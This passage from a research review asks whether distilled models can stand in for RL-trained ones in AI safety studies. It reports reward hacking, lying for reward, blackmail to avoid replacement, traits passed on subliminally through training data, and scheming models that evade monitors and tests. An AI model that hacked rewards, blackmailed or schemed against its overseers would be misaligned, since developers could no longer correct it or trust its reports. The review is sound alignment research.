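For four RL-trained models of different sizes, steering recovered about 76% of the gain on average. For four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11%, but their individual results average about 8%. Steering recovered almost nothing for the two smallest distilled models. It recovered less for the distilled models even though the researchers steered more of their tokens, 12% to 24% compared with 5% to 12% for the RL-trained models.

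Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new steps or alters the old ones. They acknowledge that the low figures could also mean their vectors failed to capture what distillation changed. All four distilled models had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so the vectors also had to make up for the difference between R1's writing style and the base model's. A student might be easier to rebuild if its teacher came from the same model family.

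QwQ-32B is the most relevant case for choosing a stand-in, because many RL-trained models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3 Think, were first trained to imitate another model. QwQ's result was close to the distilled model's and far from the result for the model trained with RL alone. If that is typical, a distilled model could be internally more similar to models trained this way than an RL-Zero model is. But this is only one model, and two models can be equally hard to rebuild for different reasons.

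### What each kind of training adds

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided some of these problems by training their own models. They applied SFT and RL separately to the same base models, using the same dataset, and compared the results with crosscoders, the tool that Baek and Tegmark used on the R1-Distill models. For each feature, they calculated:

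feature's share = strength in trained model / (strength in trained model + strength in base model)

A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means that only the trained model uses it. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But after SFT, many were above 0.8, and many others were close to 0 because the SFT model had mostly stopped using features that the base model used. After RL, few features were at either extreme.

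The distinctive features also settled later under RL than under SFT. Shi and colleagues listed the 50 most distinctive features at each of five checkpoints. Under SFT the lists overlapped heavily from early on, but under RL consecutive lists had almost nothing in common until near the end of training. Matching features between checkpoints is uncertain because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder. If the result holds, an early checkpoint of an RL run could be a poor guide to the features of a later one.

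SFT also damaged unrelated abilities more than RL did. On a test of common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT. So if a distilled model doesn't cheat when tested, it may have lost an ability that cheating requires.

The study supports the idea that RL draws on what the base model already has. Shi and colleagues found 50 features in one model that seemed to help it on several kinds of task. Amplifying them in the base model corrected between 21% and 38% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, and removing them from the RL-trained model made between 14% and 46% of its right answers wrong. These figures somewhat overstate the features' effect, because the researchers used only questions that the RL-trained model had answered correctly and the base model had not. The tests therefore could not detect cases where amplification made a right answer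 wrong or removal made a wrong answer right.

Baek and Tegmark made the distilled model deliberate at great length over "What is 5-1?" by adding a single feature, but they could not make the base model correct itself more by manipulating the relevant features. This fits the near-zero recovery for small distilled models in the steering study.

What a student copies can also go deeper than vocabulary. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers to just 920 competition problems, including the wrong answers. The student scored 61.2% on a 2024 competition, compared with 50.6% for the best of three models that other groups had trained with RL from the same base. It used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about as freely as R1, while the RL-trained models hardly used them. (RL did make such words more common in DeepSeek's much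 larger base model, so this isn't a general rule.)

Hu and colleagues then prevented the student from writing these words. Its score fell to 50.3%, but it kept reconsidering its approach in other ways, in one example by switching to Chinese. The student had evidently learned to reconsider as well as to write "wait". This is evidence against the view that imitation copies only wording, at least for habits that help with the task in nearly every trace. Reasoning about a grader may not help as consistently.

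### New solutions or more reliable ones

A model's success on a single attempt doesn't reveal which problems it could solve with more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving the second problem at least once, while the RL-trained model has no chance.

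*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in maths, programming and visual problems. On one maths benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because among the hardest school maths problems that a base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with valid reasoning.

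R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only distilled model in this comparison, beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Distillation had widened the range of problems it could solve, while RL had mostly made models more reliable on problems their base models could already solve. The ProRL result with much longer training suggests this may not be a fixed limit of RL. Yue and colleagues also left open whether RL on a larger scale could outperform the base model.

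If cheating follows the same pattern, a distilled model could learn hacks from its more capable teacher that short RL on its own base model would never have produced. A researcher using the distilled model as a stand-in might then overestimate what RL would teach a model of that size.

RL can also leave a model with quirks that come from its particular grader. DAPO-32B, one of the three RL-trained models, was trained only on problems with whole-number answers, and Hu and colleagues noticed that it would work out a fraction and then give a whole number as its final answer. It scored 68.0% on MATH500, slightly below its base model's 70.1%. Another of the models sometimes broke off mid-sentence near the maximum length allowed in training and guessed. Hu and colleagues suspect that such guesses had occasionally been right and earned a reward. There is no reason to expect a student of R1 to share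 these quirks, so studying them would require the RL-trained models themselves or students trained on their traces.

### Traits in unrelated data

Imitation can pass on behaviour that appears in the teacher's traces. Olmo 3, for example, copied R1's remarks about being evaluated, and other models copied o4-mini's cheating. Imitation can also pass on traits that don't appear in the traces, as when a model picked up its teacher's tendency to cheat at chess from sequences of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They showed that number sequences can transmit traits such as a fondness for owls and a broad tendency to misbehave, even after any reference to the trait is removed.

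In the first account of the work, Anthropic (2025) reported that this effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. In two open models, they found that a single vector added to the model's internal activity carries the trait. That might explain the restriction, because a vector that represents owls in one model could mean nothing in a model with different internals.

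It isn't clear how far the effect extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, training all of a student's weights may not pass on traits in this way. The traits were also mostly simple ones, less complex than cheating at chess. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues call for more research on complex traits.

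Traits can also cross between model families, where subliminal learning in this strict sense should not occur. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, used teachers' answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts to train students from other families. One teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on politically sensitive subjects in China. Training on its answers raised the denial rate of the student, Llama-3.2-3B, from about 1% to about 35%, even though Conmy had removed the only four answers that a classifier linked to those subjects.

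Adding 660 prompts on those subjects, answered by an honest teacher, lowered the rate to about 5%. As in Google DeepMind's experiment on doubts about the date, adding good examples worked after deletion had failed.

Blackmail was harder to pass on. In a test where a model can use an executive's affair to avoid being replaced, the teacher, Gemma 4 31B, chose blackmail nearly every time. A student trained from a Qwen base model almost never did, but the rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which already had chat training, rose from 4.7% to 25.8% after it was trained on Gemma's answers. Removing the role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26.2%, while keeping them but replacing Gemma's answers with another model's reduced it to 8.7%. Google DeepMind likewise traced blackmail in its SFT-only version of Gemini largely to the model that had written the SFT data.

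A student may behave like its teacher because it works out who the teacher is and acts on what it has read about that model. Students can pick up a teacher's identity. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* fine-tuned open models on answers from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 to everyday questions, after dropping every answer that named a model or company. Many of the students then introduced themselves as GPT or Claude. But identity doesn't explain one of Conmy's results, in which a student acquired Gemma's tendency to express despair when told repeatedly that it was wrong. After Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google, the student no longer identified as Gemma but expressed just as much despair.

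### Whether a student acquires a character

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (July 2026) examined GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that had told users they were Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot, which makes Kimi, distilled millions of exchanges from Claude. The researchers added one line to the prompt, such as "You are Claude", reasoning that a model that had learned Claude as a separate character would start to behave like Claude.

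GLM lied less when a line in its prompt said it was Claude, but most of the improvement had little to do with Claude. In scenarios that promised a reward for lying, it lied 63% to 69% of the time with no such line and 22% of the time as Claude. It also lied only 20% to 40% of the time when the line gave it another assistant's name, its own name or just the role of a helpful assistant. Even a prompt containing only the date reduced the rate to 43%.

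GLM's style changed in more specific ways. When answering as Claude, it began honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 42% of responses, up from 12%, compared with 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also exaggerated Claude's style, writing "I appreciate" in 61% of responses, compared with 1% for the real Claude.

Kimi lied about 1% of the time with or without the Claude line, and its style stayed the same. The researchers suggest that any Claude material had merged into Kimi's ordinary character, but on the safety tests that character resembled GPT-5.2 as much as Claude. Both models had a lot of other training, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of their data came from Claude, so the experiment is better evidence about the finished models than about distillation. Still, a model's claim to be Claude is not a reliable sign that it behaves like Claude.

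### Distillation as a way to remove misalignment

Developers could benefit if a student fails to acquire some of its teacher's dispositions. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a powerful model that may be scheming, which means working against its developers while appearing cooperative. The model may have become capable only through RL in environments where it often hacked the reward, and the hacking may have led it to scheme. Developers could train a weaker model that they trust to imitate the powerful one, using only traces that show the abilities they need and contain no hacks. Imitation takes far less compute than the original RL, so they could try this many times.

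Developers could instead filter hacks out of the original RL run, but the model would keep trying new answers, and RL would reinforce any hack the filter missed. A filter on recorded traces isn't under this optimization pressure, unless the teacher deliberately writes traces to defeat it.

A more speculative hope in the post is that the student might predict what various possible schemers would write, rather than being a single coherent schemer itself. Those schemers would all behave alike on the training data, but the student could behave inconsistently elsewhere, and the worse strategies among those it imitated would be easier to catch.

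Redwood Research calls these techniques mildly to moderately promising and lists several ways they could fail. The traces could contain sabotage too subtle to notice. Even harmless traces could carry so much information about the teacher that the student develops the same internal structure. Or any sufficiently capable model trained this way might end up scheming, whatever the data contain.

Subliminal learning makes the second of these risks look more serious. Redwood Research's central case is copying the abilities back into the base model that the RL started from, because this takes little compute and the base model is probably not a schemer. But the teacher and student then share a base model, which is the condition for subliminal learning. Starting from a different base model should reduce the risk, though Conmy's results suggest it would not eliminate it.

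**Using distillation for safety conflicts with using distilled models as stand-ins.** If copying removes a disposition, the student is safer than its teacher but no use for studying that disposition. If copying preserves the disposition, the student may be a good research subject, but the developer has gained nothing in safety. One way to compare cases is to calculate how much of the gap between student and teacher closes:

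gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

| Behaviour | Teacher | Student, before → after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying facts about China, after filtering | 44% | 1% → 35% | 79% |
| Cheating at chess, learned from numbers | 100% | 10.9% → 58.3% | 53% |
| Blackmail, Nemotron student, no filtering | About 100% | 4.7% → 25.8% | 22% |
| Blackmail, Nemotron student, role-play answers replaced | About 100% | 4.7% → 8.7% | 4% |

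An intermediate result is a problem for both purposes. A student that resorts to blackmail in a quarter of tests is not safe, and it is also a misleading guide to a teacher that does so in every test. Which purpose a student suits can also depend on the trait, so a general verdict on distilled models would not be much help.

The conflict is less severe when developers can choose the data. They can keep all the teacher's traces, including the hacks, to train a stand-in, and replace the bad ones to train a safer model. The two students could also be useful together. Redwood Research suggests repeating a distillation with different parts of the data left out to find which traces cause a behaviour, as a quick way to study why reward hacking generalises as it does. Repeating the RL run that often would take far more compute.

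The table does not include scheming, which would be much harder to measure. A clean result would also be difficult to interpret, because a student that had inherited scheming would try to pass the test.

### When the teacher acts as the grader

So far the students have learned from text that a teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that this is mathematically a form of RL. The student tries to reduce the KL divergence between its own next-token probabilities and the teacher's. That is equivalent to earning a reward for every token, with an advantage of:

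advantage = log p(token under the teacher) − log p(token under the student)

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the advantage is about +0.59. If the teacher would have given it 0.1, the advantage is about −1.61. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

When on-policy distillation worked, it had much the same effect as RL. The student was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the teacher was a version of the same model that another group had trained further with RL. On three years of competition problems, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. Its lead over the original model shrank as both were given more attempts. After extra attempts and a check by hand, no problem remained that only the trained student could solve. By this measure, on-policy distillation is more like RL than like SFT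 on a teacher's traces, which had widened the range of problems R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could solve.

The recovery of 88% of the teacher's gain also supports Redwood Research's point that a developer can use little compute to copy what a model learned through RL back into the model it started from. Conmy also raises the open question of whether this copies unwanted traits too.

Distillation went wrong for another pair of models, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and the base version of Qwen3-1.7B as the student. Accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers ran to the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's answers reached the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive, so the student had not copied this behaviour from the teacher.

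Cui and colleagues found the cause in the teacher's scores. They ranked the student's answers by average advantage before training began. In the successful pair, the highest-ranked answers were more often correct, and shorter. In the failed pair, they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. This is likely because any language model predicts further repetition once a text has started to repeat itself, so the teacher gave high probabilities to tokens in a passage whose opening it would never have generated. Training then made those answers more common.

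This is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, since the student earned a high proxy reward without solving the problems. It happened without any test suite or reference answer, in a student that most people would call distilled. But filling an answer with repetition is a much cruder hack than editing a test file, and nothing suggests that the student reasoned about its teacher's scores.

Cui and colleagues tried two remedies without changing the teacher. When they ignored answers that hit the length limit, average accuracy over four competitions rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. When they started from a student already trained with SFT, the problem never appeared and accuracy reached 16.4%. That student rarely wrote the answers that the teacher overrated, so training had little to amplify. The experiments cover only small models and mathematics, but by the same reasoning, the small Qwen3 models were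 probably at less risk, because they had learned from recorded answers before their teachers began to score them.

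## Choosing a model for a safety study

A distilled model is enough for studying what a finished model writes or what happens inside it, and anyone can download one and start the same day. Studying how rewards change a model requires an RL run, but the run can be small.

| Question | Least costly adequate model | Check before generalising |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model represent a behaviour that it writes about, such as refusing? | A ready-made distilled model | Repeat the main result on an RL-trained model |
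| Can a monitor detect a known hack? | A distilled model that uses the hack | Try the same monitor on an RL-trained model, preferably one that hacks silently |
| Does behaviour follow beliefs about the grader? | An RL-trained model and its checkpoint from before RL | Add a student trained on the RL-trained model's traces |
| How often does a behaviour arise in training, what triggers it, and how does it respond to a penalty? | A small model put through RL, with saved checkpoints | Vary the starting rate, the tasks and the random seed |
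| Did one company's training produce a behaviour? | That company's checkpoints and training data | Have outsiders review the evidence |

The refusal study by Yamaguchi and colleagues shows why it is worth repeating a result on an RL-trained model. They tested three distilled models and one RL-trained model, gpt-oss-20b. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated refusing from complying, and removing it made all four models comply with more harmful requests. However, the first sentence of the reasoning settled the outcome less often in gpt-oss-20b than in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so a researcher who tested only the distilled models would have been wrong to expect gpt-oss-20b to match it.

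Studying penalties requires RL but not a large model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* used Qwen3-4B to compare penalties for detected hacks with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable so that it doesn't learn to see itself as disobedient. The best remedies left the model performing about as well as one trained without the loophole. Testing the original Qwen3-4B could not have shown this, because the result concerns how the model changes when it is trained on a reward.

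### Costs and faults of each option

| Option | Main cost | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made distilled model | A download and one graphics card | Nobody can replay how its teacher acquired a behaviour |
| Distilled model with further RL | One RL run for each condition | The model may never find the hack |
| Open RL-trained model, such as gpt-oss | A download | There is no public version from before RL |
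| Series of open checkpoints, such as Olmo 3 | Testing every checkpoint | The original RL may not have produced the behaviour |
| Purpose-built model organism | From a few dozen examples to a full RL run | The training can leave artificial traces |
| A company's internal checkpoints | The company's permission | Other researchers can't repeat the work |

A ready-made distilled model may show less varied behaviour than its teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent, with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used every kind of action the teacher used, but spread its choices less evenly among them (the entropy of its actions was 0.41 bits lower). Researchers might therefore need more runs of the student to see a behaviour that is rare in the teacher.

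Training the same distilled model with SFT and separately with RL gives better evidence about RL's effects than comparing an off-the-shelf distilled model with an off-the-shelf RL-trained one. *ReJump* (2025) made a preliminary comparison between two off-the-shelf models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, and found that QwQ explored and checked its work more. But QwQ also went through SFT, on different data and at a different company, so RL is only one possible cause of the difference. *Beyond SFT* (2025) used the same safety data to train one version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with SFT and another with RL, and found that the RL version was safer.

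Further RL can also fail despite a lot of work. EleutherAI tried single attempts, second attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings on Qwen3 models before it turned to SFT and then to gpt-oss. Yudelson and Ivanov got hacking from RL, but near the end of the run gpt-oss-120b began to write random tokens in a small fraction of its answers. They discarded that part of the run and warn that the underlying problem may have affected earlier checkpoints less visibly.

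When a model has a series of checkpoints, it matters which one is studied. In several long runs by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to near zero, and it then learned to hack again, more robustly. A single checkpoint from the middle of such a run would suggest that hacking had gone away. For most of their misalignment results, the team chose a checkpoint by hand, just after hacking peaked. This makes sense for studying what hacking does to a model, but it doesn't give the typical rate over a run.

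Open models can also pass or fail safety tests for reasons unrelated to alignment. Golechha and colleagues reused six tests that Anthropic had written for Claude. In one, the original judge misclassified garbled text as strategic reasoning. Another offered the model a chance to copy itself out, but the model had to decode a simple cipher to read the offer. Most open models couldn't, so they scored 0% on misalignment, and the team dropped the test.

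### What makes a good model organism

Biologists can compare a mouse with a human. Alignment researchers can't compare a model organism with the dangerous model it is meant to represent, because that model doesn't exist yet. Golechha and colleagues therefore judge an organism by four criteria:

- **Probable:** future models are likely to show the behaviour.
- **Harmful:** it would be catastrophic if they did.
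- **Plausible history:** the organism acquired the behaviour in roughly the way a real model might.
- **Cheap:** researchers can build it quickly and try again.

Distilled models are weakest on the third criterion. Golechha and colleagues expect two models with similar training histories to have roughly similar internal representations, so that findings and remedies carry over from one to the other. This is a reasonable guess, but little evidence supports it so far. How much this weakness matters also depends on the model being studied, because a history of imitation is implausible for a company's flagship model but plausible for the many smaller models that companies distil from one.

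The criteria conflict, as the team's own work shows. Their models learned about the hacks from synthetic documents that made up one entire training stage, whereas in reality a few such documents would be mixed into a huge amount of other text. They skipped the SFT stage that teaches long reasoning, as well as DPO and character training. Their three hacks were easy to memorise, their largest model had 120 billion parameters, and silent hacking may have hidden some misalignment from their tests. The team lists all of these as limitations, but fixing them to make the training history more plausible would also make the model organism more expensive to build.

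*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used SFT with LoRA to train reward-hacking models on about 1,000 examples and sycophantic ones on about 20. This took so little compute that the researchers could repeat each configuration of their smaller models with five random seeds, which hardly anyone does with RL.

Model organisms that are cheap to train can be damaged in ways that their builders don't notice. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose that an organism must show the behaviour being studied, keep the abilities of the model it started from, and have reasoning and internal activity that look natural on unrelated prompts. Of the eleven earlier papers they reviewed, all measured the behaviour, four measured general knowledge, and only one fully reported whether the chain of thought still looked natural.

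The omission can lead researchers to underrate an interpretability tool because they test it on damaged models. Wang and colleagues took 80 released model organisms that SFT had taught a hidden decision rule, and retrained each with DPO. The originals scored 46.7% of the ideal on natural-looking reasoning, and the retrained versions did significantly better. Where retraining restored more of a model's general abilities, one common interpretability tool also became better at uncovering the rule.

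Their remedy is to average the organism's weights with those of the original model:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

Setting q to 1 gives the organism, and setting it to 0 gives the original model. A researcher can lower q until the model looks natural again, stopping before the behaviour disappears.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested distilled models directly. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they trained 96 students on transcripts from these models, each student starting from a different base model than its teacher, and matched the rates again.

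The students were much harder to interpret. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in their students. For students of DPO-trained teachers, the figure was only 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the original training data made the quirk easier to detect in the directly trained models, while a student learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary answers.

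This is the most direct evidence that an interpretability study can get different results from two models that behave alike. It doesn't show which of them an RL-trained model would resemble, because none of these models acquired its quirk through RL. It therefore makes sense to test a tool on several model organisms built in different ways, including distilled ones as a hard case.

An installed behaviour may also be fragile. *Propensities Please* (2026) found that further training tended to erode reward-seeking in a version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned to seek reward. The paper suggests that a model that became reward-seeking naturally would probably keep the trait better. If so, a model organism of this kind is a poor choice for any experiment that has to change its weights again, such as giving it new beliefs through synthetic documents.

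### An experiment to test a stand-in

Most comparisons in this field change several things at once. A cleaner test would start every model from the same place:

1. Choose a base model and a set of tasks with a known loophole, where a separate program can check the true reward.
2. Train one copy with RL until it hacks often, saving checkpoints.
3. Train a second copy by SFT on traces from the RL copy, hacks included.
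4. Train a third copy by SFT on the same number of traces from the RL copy, with the hacks filtered out.
5. Measure all three: how often they hack, what they write about the grader, how they react to new information about it, and whether a detector built on one works on the others.
6. Give all three the same further RL and measure again.

The RL run in the second step also serves as a control if the later RL uses the same recipe. It shows how quickly the base model learns to hack without prior imitation training.

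| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The unfiltered student hacks as often as the RL copy and reacts to new information about the grader in the same way | Imitation passes on the behaviour and its dependence on the grader, so the student is a good stand-in for both |
| It hacks as often but ignores the new information | The student can be used to test monitors, but not to study motives |
| It rarely hacks, then learns to under RL much faster than the base model did | The student inherited a tendency that tests before RL missed |
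| The filtered student also learns faster than the base model did | Removing the hacks did not remove the tendency |
| Neither student hacks, and neither learns faster than the base model did | Only RL on the model itself produces this behaviour, and distilled models are poor stand-ins for it |
| The three models differ before the further RL and behave alike after it | Differences measured in a distilled model say little about what it becomes |

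Filtering traces only by their final code would keep any reasoning about passing tests. Azarbal summarises *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* as finding that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still increase reward hacking. In an analysis of the traces behind this finding, half mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. It would therefore be worth training a further student on traces whose reasoning has been filtered too.

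A filter can even add information. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the possibility that a teacher's trait affects which prompts survive the filter. The remaining traces could then carry a signal as a set, even if each one passes inspection. The researchers compared traces from their biased teacher with traces from the unmodified model, using the same prompts, random seeds and filter for both. The matched experiment needs a similar control, in which a student is trained on the base model's own filtered traces.

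The design favours the transfer of hidden traits, because students are most likely to pick them up from a teacher that shares their base model. It would therefore be reassuring if the filtered student picked up none, but any traits it did pick up might not appear in models like R1-Distill, whose bases differ from their teacher's. Repeating the SFT steps with a second base model would show whether the transfer depends on a shared base.

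Nobody appears to have published the whole experiment. The closest is *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), which used the same questions to compare RL, SFT on an RL-trained model's traces, and SFT followed by RL. It measured accuracy in maths, not misbehaviour. RL alone beat SFT alone in almost every case, and SFT followed by RL beat both, though the researchers could run the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

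The study was mainly about stopping rivals from copying closed models. One defence alters the teacher's outputs so that students learn less from them. To test it, Qwen2.5-0.5B students were trained on traces from an RL-trained 1.5B model, altered strongly enough to cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% or 86%. After SFT, these students did worse than one trained on unaltered traces. After all the students received the same RL, those from the 10% and 30% conditions had almost caught up with it, but the 86% student was still behind.

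Khalifa and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in Countdown-Code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked after SFT on o4-mini's traces, but the RL that followed made hacking its usual behaviour. The same model given RL alone did not learn to hack. So RL can remove a difference between models, or produce a large one where there seemed to be none. The second round of measurements is therefore the most important part of the design, but studies of distilled models usually leave it out.

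Golechha and colleagues released their hackable environments and some Olmo 3 and gpt-oss checkpoints. Yudelson and Ivanov released their trained models and some intermediate checkpoints, but not their environments. A group could train students on traces from one of these models without first spending months getting a model to hack. The final step would still require RL with several seeds, since runs of the same recipe can differ widely.

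### Access to training checkpoints

Much of the best evidence about RL comes from models that outsiders can't examine. The study of reward-seeking in o3 needed checkpoints from before the model's safety training, and Google DeepMind's comparison needed versions of Gemini that had never had RL. Other researchers can't run new tests on those checkpoints. When the o3 effect didn't appear in Olmo 3, outsiders couldn't find out whether o3 was unusual or the Olmo test was too weak.

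EleutherAI lists user privacy, system security and the value of intellectual property as companies' reasons for this. It is working with OpenMined to show that third parties can run their own safety evaluations despite these concerns.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published in July, goes further and proposes that outsiders examine the training run as well as the finished model. It describes three levels of access:

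- **Checkpoint evaluations:** outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, or send tests for the developer to run, without seeing any training data.
- **Data inspections:** they examine the SFT data, the RL tasks and graders, and the answers the model wrote during training.
- **Process reviews:** the developer shares a record of what went wrong during training and what it changed in response.

Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well and its reasoning is too obscure to interpret. An earlier checkpoint might not meet both conditions even if the final model does. Apollo considers it likely that scheming is easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain.

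Data inspections would also help show where a behaviour comes from. A faulty SFT dataset may have taught it directly, or a slight pressure across hundreds of RL tasks may have built it up. Apollo thinks a faulty dataset would be easier to fix, and worries that developers under pressure will be quick to conclude that the dataset was to blame. Process reviews address a different problem. If a developer repeatedly notices alarming reasoning and adds examples of nicer reasoning, this may eventually have much the same effect as training against the chain of thought.

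Developers can protect secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as millions of traces, by keeping the analysis on their own machines and limiting what leaves them. They have little beyond a confidentiality agreement to protect a secret that fits into a sentence, such as a detail of the algorithm. Apollo suggests starting with a pilot on an old training run, or on only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The second pilot would be especially informative because it narrows down which training caused the change.

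One reason for caution is that Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Another is that, as Apollo concedes, the methods don't exist yet and outsiders can hardly develop them without the access in question. But checkpoint evaluations need little new science, and they wouldn't delay a release because they can run alongside training.

### The case for distilled models

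Internal checkpoints can't replace open models, because a result that nobody else can reproduce is hard to correct. Everyone has access to the same R1-Distill-Qwen-7B weights, and they will be the same next year, so a student with one graphics card can rerun a published experiment, find a mistake in the judge and publish the correction.

For many studies, a model's training history makes little difference. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, 2026) tested whether models work out answers internally before writing them down. They cut off the reasoning of three R1-Distill-Qwen models at different points, in eleven languages, and asked for the answer. On school maths, accuracy in languages such as English, French and Chinese was around 20% before the model had written any reasoning. On competition problems, these early correct answers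 largely disappeared. Liu and colleagues chose the models because they reason well and come in several sizes, and the result holds for them whatever rewards DeepSeek used to train R1.

The title of that paper refers to large reasoning models in general, though its three models share a teacher and a family of base models. Downloading and testing one RL-trained model from another company would have made the broader claim much better supported.

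When a company deploys a distilled model, that model's safety matters in its own right. Only tests of the distilled model itself can show how often it misbehaves.

It would help if papers described the training of their models more exactly than "distilled". Readers need to know which model was the teacher, whether a filter removed any traces, what training the student had before, and whether the teacher also scored the student's own answers. The last detail is easy to overlook and can matter a lot. Cui and colleagues found runaway repetition under on-policy distillation, where the teacher does score the student's answers, and it also appeared when they replaced the teacher with Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B.
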